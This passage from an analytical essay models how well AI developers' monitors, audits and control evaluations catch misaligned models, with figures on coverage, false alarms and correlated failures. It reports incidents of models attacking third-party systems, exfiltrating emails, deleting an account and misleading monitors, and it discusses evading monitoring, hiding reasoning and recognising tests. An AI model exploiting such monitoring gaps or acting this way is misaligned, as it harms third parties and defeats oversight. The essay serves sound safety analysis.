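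The system also partly controls the number of attempts. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could misbehave rarely enough that testing would miss it, but often enough that a large deployment would contain at least one case. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records that the model did badly, but that Anthropic had too little confidence in the experiment to rely on the result. So there is little evidence about how small a capable model could keep *k*.

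Anthropic made a similar argument, based on repeated chances of detection, about misalignment that spreads between copies of a model. It thought that if information that makes Claude misaligned reached hundreds of instances within a few days, some human operator would probably come across it. METR agreed for use inside the company but not for use outside it. METR also asked Anthropic to separate the claim that Anthropic would catch a large spread from the claim that an uncaught one wouldn't be catastrophic. A risk model also has to separate the chance of detection from the size of the harm.

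Mowshowitz has a different objection to the four-step argument. Developers already detect and tolerate a good deal of misbehaviour, and he doubts that the dangerous kind would stand out from it. If he is right, the monitor could flag all ten attempts and staff could treat each one as routine. The failure would then be in the step that *r* represents, and it would affect every attempt at once.

### Coverage differs between surfaces

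In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% to closer to 100%. Judging by the table above, this would raise the chance of catching a single attempt, or ten attempts on one surface, about tenfold. It would make almost no difference against a system that makes a hundred attempts at random, because a 10% sample already catches that system. Wider coverage therefore helps most against a system that makes few attempts or keeps them in one place, as a careful saboteur presumably would.

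By August, Anthropic's coverage of its internal traffic varied enormously. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a personal security blog, gives these rates:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
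| Impactful tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Averaging coverage across surfaces would hide large differences in the chance of catching harm. If a monitor had a sensitivity of 50% and each attempt were sampled independently, it would catch at least one of ten attempts 74% of the time at 25% coverage, but only 1% of the time at 0.2% coverage. According to ai.rud.is, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating occurred on the surface sampled at 0.2%.

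How well a 0.2% sample catches harm also depends on whether the monitor samples whole transcripts or individual actions. In one of the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude Opus 4.7 took about 2,000 actions, and roughly the last 150 before it lost access were part of an attack on a real company. A monitor that samples 0.2% of transcripts has a 0.2% chance of reading this one. A monitor that samples 0.2% of actions has a 26% chance of reading at least one from the attack, but without the rest of the transcript, a single action might look like a normal part of a hacking exercise.

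A developer can at least check whether unmonitored activity looks different from monitored activity. When Anthropic scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, the scan failed to run on 4% of them. Staff then did a basic review to see whether those environments looked more worrying than the others, and METR said this review substantially reduced its uncertainty. People could read a small random sample of unmonitored traffic for the same purpose. This wouldn't rule out rare sabotage, but it would be better than assuming that unmonitored activity is like the rest.

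### Alerts that people can review

A monitor catches more if it flags at a lower level of suspicion, but someone then has to read more false alarms. According to ai.rud.is, a second automated stage at Anthropic filters the alerts and passes about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) to researchers each week. The number of trajectories that people can read limits how sensitive the system can be.

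Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 innocent transcripts a week and its staff can review 50 false alarms. Suppose also that the monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score, and that the scores of innocent and harmful transcripts follow two bell curves of equal width. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *d* is the distance between the curves in standard deviations, sensitivity at a false alarm rate of *f* is

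$$s = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(f) + d\right)$$

A monitor with 80% sensitivity at a 5% false alarm rate has a *d* of about 2.5. If the company ran it on every transcript at that threshold, it would raise 5,000 false alarms a week, and staff who reviewed 50 alerts at random would see only about 1% of the real cases it flagged. The company would do better to raise the threshold until about 50 false alarms remained, and how far it must raise it depends on coverage.

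| Share of transcripts monitored | False alarm rate that gives 50 a week | Sensitivity | Chance of catching one attempt | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.5% | 46% | 4.6% | 38% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 27% | 14% | 77% |
| 100% | 0.05% | 21% | 21% | 91% |

Extending coverage from 10% to 100% is still clearly worthwhile, but it improves the chance of catching a single attempt by a factor of about 4.5 rather than 10, because the same reviewers have to handle ten times as much traffic. A recommendation to increase coverage should therefore include hiring more reviewers or building a better monitor.

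The figures in the bottom row depend on the far tail of the scores for innocent runs, which is hard to measure. METR had only about six innocent runs above its 5% threshold, and it would need 12,000 innocent runs to get six above a 0.05% threshold.

Adding an automated filter between the monitor and the reviewer makes the load manageable. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for further incidents, the first stage flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), too many for any team of people to read, so Claude reviewed them. But a filter can also discard real attacks. If the monitor flags 80% of attacks, the filter keeps 70% of those, and the reviewer recognises 90% of what arrives, the whole pipeline catches 50% of attacks. If the reviewer recognises only 55%, the rate at which Shenoy and colleagues' auditors flagged sabotaged research, the pipeline catches 31%.

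People outside the companies can't yet do this multiplication from published figures. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, looks at monitors that review transcripts after the fact. It notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. Employees may notice only the obvious cases, so this result doesn't show that the monitor has 100% sensitivity. For example, if employees notice 20% of attacks, and the monitor catches all of those and 30% of the rest, its sensitivity is 44%.

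GovAI recommends that companies report the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment and the share of synthetic attack transcripts that reach human review. The first number would give *c*, and the second would give a version of *s* that covers every step up to human review. Outsiders would still have to guess how well and how quickly reviewers judge what they read.

### What a control evaluation supplies

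Estimates of *s* usually come from control evaluations, in which a model plays the adversary and researchers count how often the monitor catches it at a set false alarm rate. METR ran monitoring experiments of this kind with GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5.

The result is a detection rate at one false alarm rate, and it applies only if the developer uses the same threshold in practice. In the example above, a company that measured a detection rate of 80% at a 5% false alarm rate, but could tolerate only 0.05% in practice, would have an actual detection rate of 21%. Readers could easily miss this if a report gave the test result and the false alarm rate used in practice in different chapters.

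A measured rate is conservative only if the test adversary is at least as capable as the real system. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6, when told to complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, did so significantly better than earlier models. Because the model could also plan completely out of view, Anthropic treated its score as an approximate upper bound. METR disagreed because it expected that more training could produce higher scores. The test adversary may therefore have been too weak to represent the worst case.

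Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had some methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable at these tasks than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had unnoticed problems.

How much a weak test adversary distorts the estimated chance of catching the system depends on the number of attempts and the share of actions monitored. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of the test adversary's attempts but would catch only 50% of the real system's. Over ten attempts with full coverage and independent detections, the difference is negligible. If the monitor instead checks a random 10% of actions, the developer would expect a 57% chance of catching the system over those ten attempts, but the true chance would be 40%. For a single attempt under full coverage, the developer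 would expect 80% and get 50%. The estimate of *s* therefore needs to be more accurate when a single attempt could be decisive than when the monitor will have many chances to catch the system.

Control evaluations also fix the number of attempts and the surface on which they happen. They provide no information about *k*, *c*, or whether the real system would attempt sabotage.

### Monitors that read reasoning

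Many monitors read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and in METR's experiments reading the reasoning made GPT-5 much easier to catch. The only internal traffic Anthropic monitors in full is outputs with extended reasoning. A large part of *s* therefore depends on what models include in their written reasoning.

Sometimes a model's reasoning contains nothing incriminating, even when the model hides nothing. When Anthropic replayed key moments of the Opus 4.7 incident, questions about who owned the target or whether the model had permission appeared in its reasoning in only 1.5% of re-runs. An early version of Opus 4.6, which broke into other companies' systems in January, never questioned its authorisation, and only 1% of its reasoning steps mentioned that it might be attacking an unrelated third party. A monitor that searched for signs that the model knew it was doing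 wrong would have found almost none. Anthropic's new reasoning monitors did catch the Opus 4.7 incident, so they can evidently detect harmful actions without an admission from the model.

A model's reasoning can also mislead monitors, as when those monitors accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. By contrast, Anthropic found that the classifiers it runs on Fable 5 to block cyberattacks would have stopped all three incidents it studied in depth, and that the classifiers in Claude Code's automatic mode would have stopped two. Three incidents are far too few to rank the monitors, but in one of them, reading more of the model's output seems to have made a monitor worse.

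It is less clear how well models can plan harm without writing it down. Anthropic tested for hidden reasoning in mathematics, which it thought should benefit from such reasoning as much as almost any subject, and saw the result as a reason for optimism about other areas. METR thought that deciding whether to cheat on a task might benefit more, because a model that kept this decision out of its written reasoning could collect the reward without setting off a monitor. METR's preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade monitoring competently with their reasoning turned off. GPT-6.2 Astra's improved evasion in some of OpenAI's tests is another reason for caution.

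A risk model can represent this by splitting *s* according to what the reasoning contains. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of attempts when the reasoning reveals the plan, 50% when it is uninformative and 10% when it is misleading. If these cases make up 60%, 30% and 10% of attempts, overall sensitivity is 70%. If the split for the next model is 30%, 40% and 30%, sensitivity falls to 50% even though the monitor hasn't changed, so the split is worth measuring again for every model. Mowshowitz also raises the possibility that a model could infer when nobody is reading its reasoning. The split in a test might then differ from the split in use.

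### How long discovery takes

The last link, *t*, depends on how long the developer takes to notice the problem. Recent incidents suggest that noticing can take far longer than responding. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, for roughly two weeks. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Although people caused that incident, the same staff would respond to a misaligned model, and they would also need to discover the problem before they could act.

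The January incident did not come to light until August, although the model gave plenty of signs that something was wrong. It had accidentally made its own task impossible, then tried to abort and failed because of a fault in the test software. Anthropic found that it tried to give up seven more times during the run, in which it also broke into third-party systems. The eight attempts to quit would have been a good reason to alert someone.

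Harm takes longer to catch when records are poor. For about eleven months, Anthropic ran its traffic from human-feedback vendors without the classifiers that block biological misuse. The setting that turned them off also turned off the logging of what they would have flagged, so reviewers had no record of the alerts they were missing. In another case described by ai.rud.is, an agent working outside Anthropic's monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

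To turn delays into a value for *t*, compare them with the time the harm takes. If discovery is equally likely at any moment and takes *D* days on average, the chance of discovering an attempt within *T* days is

$$t = 1 - e^{-T/D}$$

If discovery takes 30 days on average, the developer has a 3% chance of discovering harm in time when the harm takes a day, and a 99.8% chance when it takes six months. The same monitoring system might therefore be adequate against slow corruption of safety research but nearly useless against a model that copies itself to outside servers in an afternoon. A risk model with eight pathways needs up to eight values of *t*.

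Even a regular review may be too slow. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. If staff had reviewed alerts once a week, they would have had only a 6% to 20% chance of reading an alert raised at the start of a run before that run ended.

Past delays also give poor estimates of *D*, because the data include only discovered incidents. An incident from July 2026 that takes seven months to discover won't enter the data until February 2027. The average delay among known incidents is therefore too short, and an assessor should at least ask how many recent incidents could still be undiscovered.

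A developer needs old records to discover an incident late, so how long it keeps them limits *D*. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days for its most capable models, including for customers who had arranged for it to keep none. Anthropic wants this because a long campaign may consist of requests that each look harmless, and it caught several real attacks only by comparing many requests over time. In such cases, repeated attempts help detection more than the formula suggests, because the requests can be examined together. But 30 days of records would not have been enough to find an incident seven months later.

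### When the harm can't be undone

The formulas so far count catching any one of *k* attempts as a success for the developer. That is reasonable if harm builds up slowly or the developer can repair it, but not if a single successful attempt is enough to cause irreparable harm. For example, the second attempt may succeed before the monitor catches the fourth.

Let *q* be the chance of stopping an attempt in time and *h* the chance that an attempt causes irreversible harm if nobody stops it. Suppose the system keeps trying until the developer stops it or it succeeds. The chance that it succeeds is

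$$P(\text{harm}) = \frac{(1-q)\,h}{q + (1-q)\,h}$$

If *q* is 50% and *h* is 10%, meaning one unstopped attempt in ten succeeds, the chance of harm is 9%. If every unstopped attempt succeeds, it rises to 50%, the same as with a single attempt. If *q* is 5% and *h* is 10%, the chance of harm is 66%. In each case, the developer would be certain to catch a system that kept trying forever if its attempts could never succeed. Repeated chances to detect the system reduce the risk of irreversible harm only to the extent that its attempts tend to fail on their own.

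The Opus 4.7 incident shows how little time a monitor can have to prevent harm. By Anthropic's account, the model found the real company at action 1816, began downloading users' email addresses at action 1841 and deleted a user's account at action 1911. If a monitor had a 5% chance of catching each action and could stop the model at once, it would have had a 72% chance of preventing the download and a 99% chance of preventing the deletion. If the model had kept running until a person read the alert the next morning, both chances would have been close to zero. The download is also harder to undo, because the company can't take back copied data but might be able to restore a deleted account from a backup.

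Anthropic treats irreversible harm separately, focusing on a model that copies itself out of the company's control or sets up a lasting deployment inside the company. It expects to limit the damage in both cases. Mowshowitz rejects this argument for escape because he sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 wouldn't be quite bad. In the chain, he would set *t* close to zero for anything discovered after the model had left. I think that is the right default for irreversible harm, so a monitor that only reads transcripts afterwards should get almost no credit for preventing it.

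Credit should go mainly to monitors that can block an action before it happens, but these also have an alert budget, because every false alarm interrupts someone's work. On a task of 2,000 actions, a 5% false alarm rate would mean about 100 interruptions. Reducing that to one would require a false alarm rate of 0.05%, and at that rate the monitor in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 21%. If only 20 of the 2,000 actions could do irreversible harm, and the developer can tell in advance which ones they are, the monitor could check only those at a 5% false alarm rate. This would cause about one interruption, with a sensitivity of 80%.

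## Why several checks can miss together

Developers usually run more than one check on a model, so a risk model needs the chance that all of them miss. Suppose an audit, a set of evaluations and a runtime monitor each miss 20% of misaligned models (figures here and in later examples are illustrative unless a source is named). If the misses are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of misaligned models get past all three. With the usual 10% prior and a 5% false alarm rate for each check, the chance of misalignment would be 2.3% after one clean result and 0.1% after three.

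Independence is a strong assumption. It means that the second check catches 80% of the models that got past the first, as if getting past the first revealed nothing about how well they hide. Without that assumption, the calculation is

$$P(\text{all miss}) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\,P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2)$$

where $M_i$ means that check *i* misses. If all three checks miss exactly the same models, the last two terms are 1 and the joint miss rate is 20%.

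Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, and 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making models safe and tentatively concluded that many of their weaknesses are shared. Those seven are ways of training and designing models rather than checking them, but the same arithmetic applies to checks.

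### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, because a backup sensor is little use if the same fault disables both sensors. They call this a common-cause failure. According to *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university teaching slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, K. N. Fleming introduced the most widely used model of these failures, the beta-factor model, in 1975. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures hit every component at once and that the rest are independent.

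For *n* checks that each have a miss rate of *m*, the chance of a joint miss is approximately

$$P(\text{all miss}) \approx \beta m + \left[(1-\beta)\,m\right]^n$$

Suppose three checks each miss hidden misalignment 20% of the time, and a tenth of each check's misses come from one shared cause. That cause makes all three miss together 2% of the time, and their independent misses coincide another 0.18³, or about 0.6%, of the time. All three therefore miss together about 2.6% of the time, more than three times the 0.8% expected if the checks were fully independent.

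| Number of checks | Independent | β = 1% | β = 10% | β = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

Adding checks reduces only the second term, so when β is 10%, no number of checks can bring the joint miss rate below 2%. Once a developer has three checks, reducing β helps more than adding a fourth.

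A checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives β values between 1% and 10% for industrial sensors. I would not use those values for AI, because nobody has a comparable record of failures there. Unlike a gas leak, a scheming model might also look for a weakness shared by the checks meant to catch it.

The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared cause always defeats every check, when it may only weaken them. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish this catch-all approach from explicit modelling, which includes each known cause separately in the calculation. Evaluation awareness is a good candidate for explicit modelling. Suppose half of misaligned models recognise every test and half recognise none. Each of three tests misses 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, and misses are independent within each group. One test then misses 55% of misaligned models, and all three miss 37%,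 nearly all of them models that recognise the tests. Multiplying the three overall miss rates, as if the tests were fully independent, would give only 17%. A risk model could include evaluation awareness explicitly and keep β for unidentified causes.

### Similar models and visible reasoning

Many checks rely on language models to read transcripts, and language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models from one leaderboard on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often.

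These figures describe which wrong answer two models chose when both were wrong, so they are not values of β. A monitor that only flags or passes cases can miss in just one way. A risk model needs an estimate of how often both monitors miss the same case.

A monitor may also be too lenient towards a system that resembles it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

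Visible reasoning is another shared dependency. Auditors and monitors both read it, and Anthropic's covert-capability claim depends partly on it. Suppose three otherwise independent checks had the detection rates that METR's monitors had for GPT-5. Losing the reasoning would raise each check's miss rate from 20% to 48%, a 2.4-fold increase, but would raise the chance that all three miss from 0.8% to 11%, roughly a 14-fold increase.

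### Errors that human and AI reviewers share

Adding a human reviewer may not be enough to avoid errors that AI models share, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute explain in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research used to judge whether the next model is safe, and argue that this research could be badly misleading even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it.

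Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes only the errors that people notice. Suppose an agent's work contains 80 obvious errors, of which a reviewer catches 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which a reviewer catches 10%. The reviewer catches 74% overall. If training then removes nine tenths of the obvious errors, the work improves, but the reviewer catches only 33% of the 28 errors that remain. A second reviewer with the same blind spots would catch 13% of what the first one missed.

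Agents might also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test to the model being tested. If the agent wrote every test in the set, the same mistake could spoil all of them.

Correct research can mislead too. Ten papers might each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models acquire their character. If that theory is wrong, all ten fail together. Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to three sources: agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and both use the same methods and assumptions. They argue for these correlations rather than measure them, and they accept that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch. Still, their argument is a good reason not to count human review of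 AI-written evidence as an independent check.

### Training against a detector

A developer can also weaken a check by using it too much. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (2025) imagines a developer with a list of training methods, 10% of which produce aligned models. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

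That figure holds if the developer uses the test only for validation, which means running it at the end, discarding any model that fails and starting again with another method. If the developer instead penalises models during training for failing the test, a pass may leave the chance of alignment at 10%.

The lower figure depends on MacDermott's assumption that every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training can then make the model pass with a small adjustment that leaves it misaligned. If the few aligned models that fail are likewise close to aligned models that pass, all 1,000 models end up passing and 100 of them are aligned. MacDermott considers this outcome likely but not mathematically certain, because it depends on the path that training takes.

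If training converts only some of the failing models, the result lies between the two figures.

| Share of failing models that training turns into passing ones | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10% | 91 | 171 | 35% |
| 50% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 100% | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Even a little training against the test makes a pass much less informative. Most of the loss comes early, when many misaligned models still fail the test and can be trained to pass it while staying misaligned.

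Training can also make more models aligned, which the table leaves out. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, separates the two effects:

$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\neg A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

Here *A* means that the model is aligned, *T* means that it passes the test, and every term depends on how the developer trained it. If training against the test made 60% of models aligned but left the test worthless, a passing model would have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% from validation alone. According to the reply, this could happen if training against the test shapes a model early, before its values have settled and before it can fake a pass. Training can also backfire. If a developer rewards a model for confessing few mistakes, a dishonest model may earn that reward more easily than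 an honest one, and a pass would then be evidence of misalignment.

The 50% figure for validation assumes that the methods on the list succeed or fail independently. According to the reply, they probably don't, since the same community came up with all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the methods work and a 50% chance that none do. On average, 10% of the methods still work, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps trying until a model passes will end up with an aligned one only 35% of the time, because a misaligned model eventually passes even when no method works. Assessors should therefore ask how many models failed before one passed.

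In practice, developers look at what failed, change the training and run the test again, rather than picking methods at random. MacDermott thinks this kind of reuse does far less harm than training on the test directly, but the harm could still add up. If a tenth of the misaligned models that the test still caught learned to pass it in each round of changes, the test's sensitivity would fall from 90% to 53% after five rounds.

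Training against one check can also weaken checks that the developer never trained against. If a model is penalised for what a reasoning monitor flags, it might learn to leave its plans out of its reasoning, which would make every other check that reads the reasoning less sensitive too.

### Held-out tests, other model families and outside auditors

Held-out tests, which the developer never uses to train the model or adjust the training, avoid most of this erosion. But a held-out test that resembles the training tests will share their weaknesses, and the model's training data may include internet text describing it. A test also stops being held out once the developer changes the training in response to a failure and runs the test again. So the developer needs a supply of new tests, or must save the best ones for the final decision and be willing to discard a very expensive model that fails.

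Using monitors from different model families helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Jha (2026) found in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* that mixing model families didn't measurably improve detection of planted code flaws when the monitors were equally capable.

Outside auditors can bring their own tests, as METR did for Opus 4.6, and have less reason than the developer to want a clean result. But an outside auditor who reads the developer's transcripts with the same tools will tend to miss the same things. The model may also recognize an auditor's new tests as tests, since Muse Spark named both Apollo and METR in its reasoning.

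A better approach is to choose checks that depend on different evidence, even if some are weaker. Dung and Mai argue similarly about which safety techniques researchers should work on. Suppose a developer has one check that misses 20% of misaligned models. Adding another that also misses 20%, with β at 50%, lowers the joint miss rate to 11%. Adding an independent check that misses 40% lowers it to 8%. Training a model on correct demonstrations to recover hidden ability could be an independent check, because it doesn't rely on anything the model writes about its intentions.

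### Estimating correlation from overlap

Developers can measure how often two checks miss the same problems by running both on the same model organisms. Suppose two checks each miss 20 of 100 planted problems.

| | Second check catches | Second check misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First check catches | 68 | 12 |
| First check misses | 12 | 8 |

If the two checks were independent, about four problems would get past both, but eight do. That means the second check misses 40% of the problems that got past the first, twice its usual rate.

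Goel and colleagues build on a measure called error consistency, which compares how often two checks are both right or both wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often this would happen by chance, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here the checks agree on 76 problems out of 100. Two independent checks with the same miss rates would agree on 68 (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so *k* is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.25. A *k* of 0 means the checks agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

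Setting the beta-factor formula for two checks equal to the observed 8% gives a β of about 0.3. If a third check had the same miss rate and shared the same cause, about 6% of problems would get past all three, nearly eight times the 0.8% expected if the checks were independent. However, only 20 problems got past the first check, so the 95% interval for the second check's 40% miss rate on those problems runs from 19% to 64%. The joint miss rate for the two checks could be anywhere from about 4% to 13%.

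Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of checks can be correlated even when no pair is, so measuring pairs isn't always enough. Suppose two independent checks each miss half the time, and a third misses exactly when the first two both miss or both catch the misalignment. Every pair is independent, but all three miss together 25% of the time, instead of the 12.5% expected if all three were independent. The developer should count how often the whole set of checks misses together.

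The overlap also depends on the mix of problems. Suppose half the planted problems are easy, with each check missing 5%, and half are hard, with each missing 35%. Even if the checks are independent within each half, both will miss the same 6.25% of problems. Each check misses 20% overall, so assuming full independence would give only 4%. The joint miss rate would be higher if natural misalignment were mostly hard to find. Reporting the overlap separately for each kind of problem would help readers adjust for a different mix.

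Above all, testing on model organisms reveals a common cause of misses only if it affects those models. An overlap measured on overt saboteurs like Anthropic's could leave out cases where several checks miss together because a model recognises every test or keeps its plans out of its reasoning. To measure those cases, a developer would need model organisms trained to do these things and would have to run every check on each one.

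## How missed misalignment accumulates over successive models

A misaligned model that gets past every check stays in use until someone discovers the problem or the developer retires the model. If the checks miss the next misaligned model too, the developer has two undetected problems. A risk model that assesses each release separately leaves out the older problem.

### The accumulation equation

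Call a released model with hidden misalignment a case. The expected number of undetected cases then changes from one release to the next as follows:

$$U_{t+1} = (1-d_t)\,U_t + (1-s_t)\,n_t$$

| Term | Meaning | Data available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $U_t$ | Expected undetected cases in use before release *t* | None |
| $n_t$ | Expected new cases, before any checks | None for natural misalignment |
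| $s_t$ | Sensitivity of all the pre-release checks together | Auditing games, on planted problems |
| $d_t$ | Later discovery rate: the share of older undetected cases that someone finds before the next release | A few late discoveries |

The equation assumes that the developer repairs or withholds every model it catches.

The later discovery rate is hard to estimate because a developer's count of late discoveries reflects *d* × *U*, and nobody knows *U*. One late discovery in a year could mean that there was one undetected case and the developer found it, or that there were ten and nine remain. Anthropic's first search for security incidents found three of the four the company now knows about, so the search caught at most 75% of them, and less if others remain undiscovered.

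As an illustration, suppose a developer releases four models, each with a 10% chance of misalignment, and never discovers missed misalignment later. If sensitivity stays at 80%, each release adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 expected undetected cases, for a total of 0.08. If sensitivity instead starts at 80% and falls by 20 percentage points with each subsequent release, the total is 0.20.

| Release | Sensitivity | Expected detections | Expected misses | Total undetected |
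| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

If the releases are independent, the chance that at least one of the four is misaligned and undetected is 8% if sensitivity stays steady and 19% if it falls. As sensitivity falls, expected detections per release drop from 0.08 to 0.02, which looks like progress.

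Finding missed cases later reduces the total but doesn't eliminate it. If the developer finds 20% of older cases between releases, the totals after four releases are 0.06 and 0.16. With constant rates, the total levels off at *n*(1 − *s*)/*d*, which is 0.10 at 80% sensitivity and 0.40 at 20% sensitivity. If *d* is zero, the total keeps growing.

### When old cases create new ones

The equation treats each new case as unrelated to the old ones. But a misaligned model might sabotage safety research or poison the next model's training data, as in Anthropic's list of pathways. If each undetected case adds *g* new cases per release, the number of undetected cases grows without any other source of misalignment whenever

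$$g\,(1-s) > d$$

With *g* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, the threshold is a sensitivity of 60%. At 80% sensitivity, undetected cases fall by 10% per release, and at 20% they rise by 20%. A gradual loss of sensitivity could therefore cause undetected cases that had been declining to start increasing with each release.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a related process, in which training on synthetic data gradually dilutes the alignment that models inherit from human data. In its formula, AI verification speeds up this drift by a large assumed factor, because a verifier trained on similar data tends to accept the same plausible errors.

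Misalignment can also spread between releases, while a model is in use. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* notes that Meta's report on Muse Spark doesn't mention this. Anthropic's report on Mythos discusses this spread, and Redwood Research largely agrees with the analysis, but that report's later sections on overall risk never refer to it. A risk model can include such spread by letting *U* grow between releases.

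### Why fewer findings may not mean fewer problems

Leaving false alarms aside, the expected number of detections is

$$D_t = s_t\,n_t$$

Counts of detections therefore can't distinguish rarer misalignment from poorer detection. In the four-release example, detections fall from 0.08 to 0.02 because sensitivity falls. They would fall identically if sensitivity stayed at 80% and the chance of misalignment dropped from 10% to 2.5%. The undetected total would then be 0.05 instead of 0.20, and the fourth release would add 0.005 instead of 0.08, a 16-fold difference. More detection counts wouldn't help, since even a perfect estimate of *D* gives only the product of the chance of misalignment and sensitivity.

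False alarms can also hide the decline. With a 5% false alarm rate, the expected number of flags per release falls from 0.125 to 0.065. A developer that counts unconfirmed flags would therefore see them fall by about half, while true detections fell by three quarters.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) warns that fixing the failures that checks find can make the checks worse at detecting misalignment, because repeated safety training can overfit to the evaluations that found those failures. Changes to the tests can also make successive models harder to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, should estimate a quantity defined by an explicit threat model. Unless the tests of two releases measured the same quantity, a lower rate of successful attacks on the newer release may reflect differences between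 the tests more than differences between the models.

### Theorem, toy model and measurement in Canale's paper

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* deals with the same problem by distinguishing observed, audited and true alignment. Canale's toy model is a special case of the accumulation equation in which sensitivity is 100% for three kinds of failure and zero for deception, and nobody discovers hidden failures later.

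The most useful general result is a theorem about audits. With *C* corrected failures, *U* hidden ones and an audit that finds an average of *pU* of them, audited alignment exceeds true alignment by

$$\frac{C}{C+pU} - \frac{C}{C+U} = \frac{(1-p)\,C\,U}{(C+pU)(C+U)}$$

With 80 corrected failures, 20 hidden ones and *p* = 50%, audited alignment is 89% and true alignment is 80%. This kind of audit can't make alignment look worse than it is unless it raises false alarms. If it reported ten real failures and 15 imaginary ones, audited alignment would be 76%.

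A developer who doesn't know *p* therefore learns only that true alignment is at most 89%. Dividing the ten findings by a known *p* gives the correct 80%, but this is an estimate rather than an upper bound. If the audit happened to find only seven failures, the same correction would give 85%.

| Result | Status |
| --- | --- |
| An audit without false alarms never understates true alignment | Theorem |
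| If several kinds of failure follow different power laws, a single power law fitted to small models underestimates failures in larger ones | Theorem |
| Observed alignment stays at 100% while true alignment falls | Toy model |
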